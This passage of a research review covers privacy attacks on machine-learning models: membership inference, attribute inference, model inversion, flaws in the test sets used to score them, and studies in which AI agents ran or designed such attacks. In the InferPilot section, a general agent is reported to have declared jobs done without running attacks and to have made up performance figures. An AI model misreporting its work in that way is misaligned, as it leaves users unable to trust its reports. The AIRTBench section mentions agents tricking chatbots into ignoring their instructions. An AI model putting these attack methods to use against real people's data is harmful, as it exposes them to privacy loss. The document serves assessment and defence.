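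A developer can check a model's vulnerability with little computation and without running an attack, by dividing its average error on new data by its average error on the training data. Both use the error measure that training minimises. Across 41 set-ups, models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The overfitted photograph model had a ratio of 71, even though its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on new photographs than on the training ones.

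Computing time wouldn't stop an attacker on small models like these. The team trained 256 reference models in about 29 hours, or seven minutes each. Getting the data is harder, because the reference models need records much like the clinic's own, which an AI agent can't supply.

### The dispute over language models

Language models have been harder to attack. Duan, Suri and colleagues ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same public collection of text (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code, where it reached about 0.72.

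One explanation for the attacks' weak results is that these models train on an enormous amount of text and go through it only about once, so each document has little effect. The attack's success rose steadily when models went through their data more times, and most of the earlier successes had come from models that trained on the same examples more than ten times. The other explanation is that members (texts in the training data) and non-members often share wording. In the Wikipedia passages left out of training, 32.5% of seven-token sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few tokens in a member was enough for the attacks to class it as a non-member, often more confidently than they classed true non-members. Requiring an exact match is a poor definition of membership for privacy, since a medical letter with three words changed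 can still contain the same diagnosis.

Those attacks were weak, though. Most used no reference models, and the one that did borrowed an existing model. Nobody knew whether a stronger attack would do better, because training reference models the size of a language model is so expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models.

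LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained the way developers normally train them, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size. With ten passes, one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797, yet at the strictest thresholds LiRA identified fewer members of the training data than it had after fewer passes. Its verdicts on individual examples were also unstable and could change with the order in which a model went through its training data.

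For one model, only 713 of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members were members, even though half of all the candidates were. If 1 candidate in 100 had been a member, only about 2.4% of accusations at the same threshold would have been correct. The team couldn't extract any of the 713 in a realistic number of attempts, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 for a 90% chance of success. A developer who has tested for one of these risks, extraction or membership inference, therefore can't assume the model is safe from the other.

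Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker, cheaper attacks could achieve. That seems right for models of the sizes they trained, and an attacker who can't train 128 copies of the target will usually do worse than they did. The bound is less reassuring for fine-tuned models, such as the shop's support chatbot, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times.

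### Test sets that give the answer away

Other researchers had meanwhile reported AUCs of around 0.8 against language models. Most of those tests had a basic flaw. Developers rarely publish a random sample of text that they held back from training, so researchers had to assemble the non-members themselves, usually from newer text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, took eight published test sets and built "blind" classifiers for them, which looked at the text and never at the model. On all eight, the blind classifier beat the best published attack. Four of them show how:

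| Test set | False-alarm rate | Members caught by best attack | Members caught by blind classifier | What gave members away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Members predate 2017 and non-members postdate 2022, so their words differ |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | The site had changed the format of its prefaces |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | A translation program had produced the non-members' captions, so they lacked certain characters |
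| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | Papers that cite only work from before 2022 are almost certain to be old |

An attack that scores well on such a test may only be detecting old text, so the scores aren't evidence that the models leak training data, though they may still do so. The problem is hard to avoid. One research team had narrowed the time gap between members and non-members to a single month, and a blind classifier still slightly beat the best attack by picking out words that were more common in the earlier month.

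A milder version of this worry applies to the Wikipedia extraction test described earlier, because its control passages are all newer than the training passages. If newer text is harder to guess, the control rate will be too low and the test will overstate memorization.

### Repairing the tests

Das and colleagues recommended testing only on models whose developers had split the data at random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get such a split after the fact. Some open models come with their full training order and with copies saved during training. Because the developer shuffled the text beforehand, the text a model trained on before a given copy was saved comes from the same mix as the text it trained on afterwards. The earlier text supplies the members and the later text the non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.505 on this split, as they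 should. None of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The team didn't test LiRA because it takes so much compute.

They also explain why removing duplicates can bias a test. Researchers often delete non-members that resemble something in the training data. If two near-copies of a rare document are both in the non-member set, both remain, whereas a developer who removed duplicates from the training data would have kept only one. On some parts of MIMIR, a test set that Duan and colleagues built with this kind of filter, other researchers' blind classifiers reached an AUC of 0.86. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) also used MIMIR to measure its AI agents' gains of up to 0.18 in AUC over human-designed attacks.

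*CheckMIABench* covers only the main training stage. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also covers the later stages, using the open OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. It matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, which brought the average blind score down to 0.50. The best of 18 attacks, one of the simplest, averaged an AUC of 0.68. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how small an ordinary compression program can make it. Curated maths problems were by far the easiest to detect, and on ordinary pretraining text the same attack averaged only 0.59. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members moved AUCs by up to 0.42, so a badly built test can easily matter more than the choice of attack.

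Tests that compare training documents with similar unseen ones are better when the training documents are chosen at random. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert while re-running a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B. The developer's released model had gone through the same stage without those documents, so it served as a near-perfect reference model, which no real attacker would have.

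Even so, for documents that the model trained on once, the AUC was 0.767 and the hit rate at 1% false alarms was 3.8%. A refined score raised the hit rate to 8.8%, close to the rate in the worked example above, and separate thresholds for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%. Even at 31.4%, only about one accusation in four is right if 1 candidate in 100 is a member. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

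The coin flip also showed that the model's predictions improved on scientific papers it had never trained on, because the inserted documents included many similar ones. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional gain on papers that were themselves inserted. An attacker who compared the model before and after training, without matched controls, could easily conclude that it had trained on papers that merely resembled its training data.

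Repetition makes documents easier to detect, just as it makes them easier to extract. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers several times, the attack began to catch most of them, at a 1% false alarm rate, somewhere between four and eight copies. When they averaged the scores of 20 documents to test whether the group had been in the training data, the AUC reached 0.99. Someone with many documents in the data, such as a patient with years of letters, is therefore probably easier to detect than the single-document results suggest, though the team tested papers and web pages, not people's files. Training the model further as a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't rely on that step to hide who was in the data.

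## Testing whether records can be rebuilt from a model

In membership inference, the attacker starts with a complete record. In attribute inference, the record is missing a value, such as a patient's genetic marker, and in model inversion the attacker may have only a name. The less the attacker starts with, the harder it is to tell whether the result is information about a real person or a plausible invention.

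### Filling in one missing detail

The warfarin attack by Fredrikson and colleagues shows how attribute inference works. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight, but not which of three versions of one gene the patient has. The attacker runs the patient's details through the dosing model with each version and sees which suggested dose comes closest to the real one, giving more weight to common versions. This needs only the model's answers and some published statistics. A model the researchers trained specifically to predict the gene version did only about five points better than the attack.

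The attack succeeds mostly because the gene affects how much warfarin anyone needs. It worked nearly as well on patients outside the training data. To find out whether a model leaks its training data, a tester has to compare the attack's results on people in that data with its results on people outside it, and with guesses made without the model.

The lifestyle surveys that Fredrikson and colleagues studied a year later did leak. Other people had published models built from them on BigML, a commercial marketplace, and the team downloaded the models and attacked them on its own computers. In one survey, 57 of 332 respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. The attack that used the models' respondent counts identified 12 of them, with no false accusations. In the larger survey it found only about 20 of the roughly 2,900 people who had watched pornography, again with no false accusations.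 Its overall accuracy there was 80.3%, worse than the 82.0% from answering "no" for everybody. As with membership inference, average accuracy hides an attack that is useless on most people but reliable on a few. The attack was much less precise for people left out of the training data, so the models were leaking information about the people they were trained on.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested what an attacker could guess without the model by using imputation, a routine statistical technique that fills gaps in a record using correlations in similar records. On census data and Texas hospital records, earlier published attacks inferred nothing from the model that imputation couldn't infer without it. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

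They then varied how many similar records the attacker already had. The table shows how many of each attacker's 100 most confident guesses that a hospital patient was Hispanic were right:

| Similar records the attacker has | Imputation, no model | Attack using the model's answers | Attack using the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

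An attacker who has 5,000 records gains nothing measurable from the model, but having the weights doubles the success of an attacker with only 50, because the model substitutes for the data they lack. Most unskilled attackers would be in the bottom row. Against a service that returns only answers, two thirds of their best guesses would be wrong.

Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk of having a trait inferred was about the same for people inside and outside the training data. By the standard Shokri and colleagues proposed, this isn't a leak, but Jayaraman and Evans count it as a privacy risk because the model makes guesses about individuals more accurate. Developers need both views for different decisions. Deleting someone's record or training with differential privacy limits what that record adds to the model, but if a correlation across the whole population reveals the trait, the developer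 has to decide whether to release the model at all.

### Rebuilding a whole input

An attacker can try every possibility for a gene with three versions but not for a photograph. Even the small black-and-white pictures in the 2015 face study had 10,304 pixels. The face attack instead starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes it to raise the model's confidence that it shows the target. An attacker with the weights can calculate which change to make, while one without them has to estimate it by sending the model many slightly different images. Without the weights, the attack took about a minute per face on the simplest of the three models, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face on the other two.

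Searching pixel by pixel also produces unrealistic images, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, because many meaningless patterns score highly too. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the solution that most researchers now use. They train an image generator on public photographs to turn lists of numbers into realistic faces, then search for the list whose face scores highest. This made the attack work on larger neural networks, where earlier attempts had been unconvincing. But with this method, a realistic face is not evidence of a leak, because the generator draws realistic faces whatever the target model has learned.

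Claims that someone has "rebuilt training data" can refer to three quite different results:

- A typical member of a class. If a hospital's model sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", inversion might yield a typical tumour scan that matches no patient. This reveals little unless the class contains only one or two people.
- A recognisable likeness of one person. This is possible when each class is a person, as in face recognition.
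- An actual training record, such as one particular photograph with its background and clothing.

Most inversion research aims for one of the first two. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that two well-known attacks using confidence scores mainly seek representative images of the target person. The 2015 study also tested only for likeness. Each model was trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people, and the line-ups that judges saw contained photographs from outside the training data. Success therefore showed that the attack had captured a face, not that it had recovered a photograph.

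Fredrikson and colleagues thought the attack would seem impossible if a service returned only a name. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), later researchers carried it out by making small changes to an image and noting when the name changed. This worked in a test on 1,000 celebrities, described below, though the target was a research model, not a commercial service. Withholding confidence scores makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

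Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, extended inversion to models that give written answers to questions about images. They fine-tuned four open-weight models to name the person or dog breed in a picture. They then used full access to the weights to search for images that would make a model give a chosen name. Crowdworkers and Google's Gemini 2.0 compared each resulting image with four real photographs and judged whether they showed the same person or breed.

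| Model | Fine-tuned on | Crowdworkers said yes | Gemini said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 530 people | 56.9% | 61.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 530 people | 57.2% | 47.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 530 people | 53.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 530 people | 54.5% | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 1,000 celebrities | 61.2% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 120 dog breeds | 55.4% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline figure is the crowdworkers' 61.2%. But their scores hardly vary from row to row, while Gemini's range from 32% to 78%. People answering at random would say yes about half the time, so the crowdworkers' scores are weak evidence that the images were good likenesses. Asking them to pick the matching image from a line-up would have been a better test. Gemini's highest score is for dogs, where success means drawing the right breed and doesn't expose anyone.

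The team also attacked two of these models as their developers released them, without fine-tuning. This is closer to a real attack, but they give no success rate and show only example pictures of celebrities, who may appear in the training data many times. If images behave like the email addresses in the Enron tests, someone who appears only once is much safer.

### How the usual score misleads

Almost all recent inversion research measures success with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. If this classifier assigns the rebuilt image to the intended person, the attack counts as a success. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked 27 published set-ups by having Gemini compare the rebuilt images with real photographs. In one, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 28.4%. No set-up reached 80% by Gemini's judgement,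 though several had scored above 90%. The table shows two attacks, each run with two different image generators against the same model:

| Private photographs | What the generator learned from | Usual score | Gemini's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 people | Faces from the photo site Flickr | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| 530 people | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 celebrities | Other celebrities in the same collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |
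| 1,000 celebrities | Faces from Flickr | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The second row shows the problem most clearly, because nearly three quarters of the images counted as successes under the usual score even though the generator had learned only from art. The last two rows show how much the attack depends on having pictures similar to the private ones. An attacker who wants to rebuild unusual images, such as one clinic's scans, may not have similar pictures.

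Ho and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to the search itself, which finds patterns that raise the target model's confidence even if people can't see any likeness. A second classifier trained on the same photographs tends to respond to the same patterns. To test this, they gave the second classifier images that Gemini had rejected, and in one set-up it still assigned 89% of them to the intended person. When they gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the private set, it agreed with the name less than 1% of the time.

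Gemini also makes mistakes, so even the lower success rates may be slightly too high. On 215 rebuilt images for which at least three of four people agreed, it accepted 22.9% of those that people had rejected. In a separate comparison with human judgement, its false-positive rate was 15.1%, against 43.7% for the usual score. The success rate of the attack given only names fell fairly little, from 80.9% to 72.9%.

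A low score can also be wrong. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that developers have mostly tested their defences against a fixed attack that the defence happens to disrupt. They made simple changes to the attack and ran it, with full access to the weights, on 13 research models, nine of which had published defences. Measured leakage on the set of 530 people rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increase, for one defence, from 10.5% to 69.2%. These figures come from the usual kind of classifier, so some of the increase could be false positives. But for the undefended model and most of the defended ones, the rebuilt faces were also closer to the real photographs when measured with a separate face-recognition network.

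The choice of classifier also made a large difference. When faces were rebuilt from a model trained to resist manipulated images, the standard classifier recognised the target in 43.0% of them. A classifier also trained to resist such images recognised the target in 90.1% of the same faces. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as definitive. The higher figure may reflect visible features that the standard classifier missed, or the second classifier may share blind spots with the attacked model, as Ho and colleagues would suspect.

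A more basic problem for unskilled attackers is that they need a photograph of the target to tell a good likeness from an invented face, and if they have one, they hardly need the attack. Inversion would be more useful for images that nobody can find elsewhere, such as medical scans, but the tests above mostly used faces of well-known people.

### What to ask about a claim

An assessor who reads that someone rebuilt records from a model should ask:

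1. Who or what was in the class? If many people share it, the result is a typical member, and the assessor should ask what it reveals about any one of them.
2. Is there a comparison with photographs the model never saw? To show that a training record came out, the rebuilt image should be closer to a training photograph than to other photographs of the same person. Without that comparison, the evidence supports a likeness at most. For a guessed trait, the equivalent is a guess made by imputation.
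3. How often did the judges accept the wrong person? The 2015 study left the target out of some line-ups and let judges answer "not present", which gives a direct measure. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) advises combining several measures because no single one establishes inversion.
4. What did the attacker have? Most of the results above required the weights, so they apply directly to open-weight models. For a service that returns only answers, the assessor should ask for a test with that access and a realistic number of queries. The tester should also say where the generator's pictures came from.
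5. If the reported leakage is low, did the testers adapt the attack to this model? If they ran only a standard attack, the low figure may mean that the attack failed for reasons that a better one would overcome.

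## What AI agents have done when set to run these attacks

Specialists ran almost all the attacks described so far. Since 2025, a few research teams have had AI agents do parts of this work, from running ready-made attacks to inventing new ones. In each case, people also supplied something that an unskilled attacker would have to get elsewhere, and that help matters as much as the success rate.

### Running ready-made attacks

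The test closest to an unskilled attacker's situation is in *InferPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The team built the system for service owners, auditors and regulators who have to assess a model but couldn't carry out an attack themselves. They first published it under a different name in *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, November 2025).

The user briefly describes what the target service does, such as predicting people's ages from photographs, and gives its address and its input and output formats. One agent decides which attacks this information allows and starts a separate agent for each. Each of these agents chooses a dataset, a model design and training settings, runs the attack, and writes a plain-language report that explains the result and suggests defences.

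The researchers built 20 image-classification services to attack, using five public photo collections and four model designs. InferPilot, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, carried out every applicable attack in all five runs on every service. An earlier agent designed for general machine-learning experiments did so in 26.3% of runs, with the same attack programs, data and models. An InferPilot run cost $0.627 in model fees on average and took about 17 minutes.

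Completing a run means that the attacks ran to the end, which they can do without learning much. To judge how well they worked, Wu and colleagues compared them with a human expert using a standard toolkit:

| Measure | InferPilot | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Attribute inference, accuracy (12 face services) | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Rebuilding training images, average error (lower is better) | 0.0529 | 0.0513 |

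The expert had an advantage over a real attacker because they knew how each target had been trained and used the same model design and settings, which an outsider wouldn't know. But they kept the toolkit's defaults instead of tuning the attack to each service, because doing so 20 times would have taken too long. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined specialist might do better.

The agent's results could also vary widely between runs. On one service trained on photographs of celebrities, its attribute inference averaged 79.0% with a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points, compared with 89.1% and 0.3 points for the expert. An unskilled attacker who ran the agent once on such a service could get a much worse result than the average without knowing it.

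The services were easy targets for membership inference. The researchers trained each model on only 3,000 or 5,000 photographs, with 300 passes through them, which encourages the overfitting that makes such attacks work best.

Accuracy is also the wrong score for judging individual accusations. If the attack made mistakes equally often on members and non-members, an accuracy of 82.2% would mean that it wrongly flagged 17.8% of non-members. If 1 candidate in 100 were a member, only about 4% of its accusations would then be right. Wu and colleagues don't report a hit rate at a low false-alarm rate.

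The other two scores are even weaker evidence of leaks. For attribute inference, the agent used a second connection to the face services, which returned the model's internal representation of each photograph. It then guessed a trait such as gender. Someone who already has the photograph can usually see that trait, and the researchers didn't compare people inside the training data with people outside it. For rebuilt images, the score is the average squared difference from the real training images. Without a figure for how close a generic face would come, it can't show that the rebuilt faces are recognisable.

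### Tighter access and weaker models

Wu and colleagues also tested InferPilot when five of the services returned only the predicted label, without output probabilities. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 74.5% and from 86.6% to 77.8% on the two collections of animals and vehicles. On the three face collections, it fell from 81.6% to 74.9%, stayed at about 83%, and rose slightly from 73.0% to 74.7%. Withholding probabilities therefore reduced the agent's accuracy on three services but not on the other two. The agent detected that it had only labels and picked a suitable attack, but the researchers had first added a program for that attack.

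The researchers tested a limit of 3,000 queries only on model stealing, which means training a copy that behaves like the target and doesn't by itself reveal training records. Under the limit, the agent did better when it chose queries by a method the researchers had supplied than when it chose them at random. The largest gain was on the celebrity photographs, where the copy's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.0%. These results don't show how a limit would affect the privacy attacks.

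The underlying model mattered a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every run and GPT-4 Turbo completed about 82%. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8×22B and Llama 3.1 70B, often got stuck, trying commands that didn't exist and repeating the same action. On average, a single action made up 88.6% of Mixtral's steps and 72.9% of Llama's.

Newer models had fewer problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on all 20 services, and the older DeepSeek V3 on 18. Because DeepSeek V3.2 is open-weight, an attacker could run it where no chatbot company would see the misuse. The failures Wu and colleagues describe don't include refusals to carry out the attacks.

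### What InferPilot was given

The agent had less to do than the phrase "without human intervention" suggests, because the researchers supplied:

- Working programs for every attack. The agent chose values for them and ran them.
- Datasets to choose from. These included the other half of each collection that the targets had been trained on, so there was always a near-perfect match on the list.
- Candidate model designs, including the four that the targets used.
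- Written guidance for each difficult decision, such as how to recognise a suitable dataset.
- The services themselves, with generous access and no one watching for suspicious queries.

The guidance made a large difference. In one experiment, the researchers kept the multi-agent setup but removed the specialised steps that contained the guidance, so the agents chose datasets, models and settings more or less at random. On one celebrity service, membership inference then scored 19.1%, against 73.5% for the full system. Guessing would be right half the time on a balanced test.

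An ordinary agent of that period might have made the same mistakes as the general agent if someone had asked it to run these attacks. The general agent sometimes declared the job finished without running any attack. In one case, it was supposed to infer traits from faces but chose photographs of animals and vehicles as the data. When results were missing, it sometimes made up performance figures, which an unskilled attacker would probably believe.

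InferPilot also struggled to go beyond the programs it was given. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues gave it a basic program for making small changes to images that cause a classifier to misread them. The agent improved the program's settings, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 10% on four of five services, but its attempts to turn the program into a more advanced attack failed and introduced many bugs. The team ran no large tests on language models because strong attacks on them need too much computing power. A small test of whether an example had appeared in a chatbot's prompt reached accuracies of 75.5% to 88.75%, but it detected text shown to the chatbot during use, not training data.

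### Working out an attack without a program

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to work out the attack themselves. The researchers work at Dreadnode, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. They used 70 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to make a system reveal a hidden string of characters. Each agent got the same description and starter code as human players, and could write and run Python programs. Most of the 12 models had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

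Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 puzzles at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of all its attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 puzzles and Llama 3.3 70B solved none. Many of the successes involved tricking a chatbot into ignoring its instructions, which is a different skill from extracting training data.

Only five of the puzzles were about model inversion, and none was about membership inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 32.0% of its inversion attempts, GPT-4.5 in 13.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.0% and DeepSeek R1 in none. The success rate in the paper's abstract is below 26% for even the best models, which doesn't match its detailed results. Claude's successes all came from two puzzles, which it solved in eight of ten attempts each. No model solved any of the other three, including "Invert the Model", which the designers rated hard.

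Solving one of these puzzles doesn't mean recovering a person's data, because an agent succeeded by submitting a string that the designers had hidden. One of the two inversion puzzles that agents solved shares its name with the word-guessing game Semantle. The results are evidence that agents can explore an unfamiliar model and write code to probe it, but they don't measure how much of a real training set an agent could rebuild.

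The hidden string also let the platform tell agents whether each answer was right. Across all attempts, the models submitted 73,182 wrong strings. DeepSeek R1 averaged 24.5 per attempt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.8, and one attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro included 803. On a puzzle about grouping data, Claude submitted 71 wrong answers before the right one. A real attacker trying to rebuild a patient's record would get no such feedback, so the right answer would look no more plausible than the wrong ones.

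Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $6.70 per attempt on average. Successful attempts usually cost between a fraction of a cent and about $6, while failed ones cost up to $133.35 because the agents weren't allowed to give up. An unskilled attacker who couldn't recognise a hopeless attempt would also keep paying for it.

Dawson and colleagues also report that agents took minutes to solve puzzles that took people hours or days, and were over 5,000 times faster on hard ones. The human times probably include sleep and other work, since the average was 41.6 hours on one puzzle that 82% of players solved. The agents had internet access and almost all the puzzles were public, so published solutions may have helped them.

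These results are for models released up to spring 2025. AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so today's agents may succeed where those failed. An attacker also may not need an agent to write the program. According to Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026), the company's commercial testing product now includes membership inference and model inversion attacks that customers can run without writing code for them. Dreadnode gives no success rates, but its product shows that the kind of ready-made programs Wu and colleagues had to assemble are starting to be sold as a package.

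### Agents that design new attacks

An attacker who runs a published attack can get at most what specialists could already get. Two teams, working separately, have tried to go further by having agents invent new ways to tell whether a piece of data was in a model's training set. Both teams call their system AutoMIA.

Tran and colleagues, at Emory University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used an open-weight model, Qwen3 80B, and let it try 100 designs in about two hours. The system works in a loop:

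1. An agent proposes a new way to score a text, described in plain words, or improves one of the best designs so far. For new ideas, another agent checks that the design isn't too close to an earlier one.
2. A programming agent turns the description into code and fixes it if it crashes.
3. The system runs the code on texts that the researchers have labelled as members or non-members and calculates the AUC.
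4. Another agent writes notes on why the design worked or failed, and stores them for later rounds.

The researchers then checked by hand that the best design was correct and measured it on a second set of labelled texts that the agents hadn't seen. In one test, the AUC fell from 0.703 to 0.594 when the system kept only code and scores, without the plain-language notes.

The table compares the agents' best designs with the best human-designed attack. In the tests on Pythia and OPT, two open models, the attacker sees only text that the model generates. In the tests on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the attacker also sees that working.

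| Model and text | AUC, human design | AUC, agents' design | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, human design | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, agents' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, scientific papers | 0.547 | 0.730 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B, computer code | 0.664 | 0.750 | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, medical papers | 0.689 | 0.729 | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| OPT 7B, scientific papers | 0.542 | 0.713 | 2.0% | 9.2% |
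| OPT 7B, computer code | 0.620 | 0.652 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| OPT 7B, medical papers | 0.676 | 0.729 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning model, scientific papers | 0.777 | 0.827 | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| Reasoning model, books | 0.799 | 0.843 | 8.2% | 18.5% |

The agents beat the human design every time. The most striking result is the rise from 0.547 to 0.730, but in that test the hit rate rose only from 6.0% to 8.0%, so the attack could confidently identify few more texts than before. Even at the highest hit rate in the table, 18.5%, only about one in six flagged texts would actually be training data if 1 candidate in 100 were.

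Some of the gain may come from differences between the test passages rather than from the models. The tests on Pythia and OPT used MIMIR, and blind classifiers also score well on parts of it, as noted earlier. One of the agents' designs, for OPT on scientific papers, counts the rare words in a passage that the model fails to reproduce, and treats a higher count as a sign that the passage was in the training data. But a model that had memorized the passage should reproduce more of those words. The agents described the failures as the model "revealing its rigid recall", and Tran and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. A likelier explanation is that the member passages contained more rare words, so the score partly measures the text rather than what the model memorized.

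Agents that search for a high score generally run this risk. If members and non-members differ in some way unrelated to training, a search through 100 designs is likely to find that difference, and the agent will give a plausible explanation for the result.

The problem is clearest in the tests on models that handle both images and text, where a blind classifier that looked only at the images, without using the model, beat the agents' attacks. In one test, the members were photographs from an older collection and the non-members were newer uploads to Flickr. The agents improved an attack based on the model's scores for the image, raising its AUC from 0.590 to 0.770, but the blind classifier reached 0.944. At a 1% false positive rate, the blind classifier identified 67.9% of members and the agents' attack identified 4.4%. In the other test, the non-members were AI-generated images, and the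 blind classifier scored 0.796 and the agents' attack 0.752. Tran and colleagues report these comparisons themselves and say that both memorization and the differences between the sets may contribute to the results.

Some of their other findings make the system look more useful to an unskilled attacker. The agents did about as well without a human-designed attack to start from, and the final AUC differed by less than 0.01. A stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a better attack than Qwen3 80B in the one test that compared them. The system's weaknesses also look easy to fix. 15% to 20% of designs never ran successfully, partly because the researchers allowed only a fixed set of software libraries.

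The need for labelled examples is harder to remove. The agents learned from texts that the researchers had labelled as members or non-members, so someone attacking a clinic's model would need to know a number of its patients before the agents could start. An attacker couldn't count on labelled examples of a different kind of text, because the best attack design for scientific papers did well on mathematics and medical papers but poorly on computer code.

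### A stricter test of the agents' designs

*AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, developed at the National University of Singapore. It uses the same basic loop, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the main underlying model, and ran for ten rounds on a single consumer graphics card. The attacker needs the target model's detailed output scores for every token, and the agents again need known members and non-members. Liu's team gave the attacker this much access to find out how strong such attacks can get. A model's owner or auditor would normally have this access, as Liu's team points out, but an outsider often wouldn't.

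The main tests show large gains in some cases and almost none in others. On short descriptions of images, the AUC against the model LLaMA-Adapter was 0.778, up from 0.616 for the best existing method. Against LLaVA, it was 0.994, up from 0.993. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions that were not in the training data, so differences in style could have helped every method.

The team then made two checks that many attack papers leave out. First, they had the agents design attacks using half of the labelled data, then tested those attacks on the other half. The five best designs had AUCs between 0.773 and 0.792 on the half used for design, but only between 0.663 and 0.741 on the other half, because the agents had partly fitted their attacks to the examples they were given.

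The other check used 500 members and 500 non-members, all from the pool of text that the developer of OLMo 3, an open model, drew its training data from. The best agent-designed attack had an AUC of 0.723, and the best existing method 0.716. With 500 texts on each side, an AUC typically varies by about 0.016 through chance alone, so the difference could easily be luck. At a 5% false alarm rate, the agents' attack caught 24.0% of members and the existing method 21.6%.

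Liu and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that the agents matched the best human-designed attack with little human effort, but not their stronger claim that the agents' designs keep a clear advantage under the stricter conditions. The result is still useful to an auditor who can't choose between a dozen published attacks, but an attacker would need to have the labelled data already.

### Giving the agent the answer, or generating the data

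Agents have also been used to recover passages of books from language models. In RECAP, which Duarte and colleagues published in October 2025, the target model writes its version of a passage, a second model compares it with the real text and turns the differences into hints, and the target model tries again. With GPT-4.1 as the target, the average overlap with the real passage rose from 0.38 to 0.47. Overlap is scored from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

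The loop works only for someone who already has the book. A publisher could use it to gather evidence that a model was trained on a particular title, but it can't help someone find a phone number they don't know. The hints could also raise the overlap by themselves, because they come from the real text. A gain is evidence of memorization only if it is clearly larger than the gain for books the model can't have seen.

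An attacker who lacks data can sometimes generate it. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye et al., USENIX Security 2025) used generative AI to produce the data that attacks on image and text models normally need. With this data and only black-box access, its membership inference and model inversion attacks did about as well as older ones that had access to the target's training data and weights. This weakens the assumption that the need to collect similar data will stop most attackers, and it makes InferPilot's ready supply of matching photographs look less unrealistic.

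But generated data can replace only some of what is missing. A generator makes good photographs of dogs because it was trained on many, and it may be much worse at imitating one hospital's laboratory records. An attacker also can't learn from generated data who a clinic's real patients are. People designed and ran the attacks in this study, so it doesn't show that an agent would think to generate data or notice if the results were poor.

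### What the agents did and what people did

None of these studies tested what an unskilled person could achieve with an agent. Specialists set up the agents and knew which results were right. The targets were research models, puzzles or, in RECAP's case, commercial chatbots tested on published books.

The table separates what the agents did from what people contributed. Today's agents can probably write many of the programs that people supplied in 2025, but better programming won't produce a list of known members, the text of a private document or a way to check whether an answer is true.

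| Study | What the agent did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
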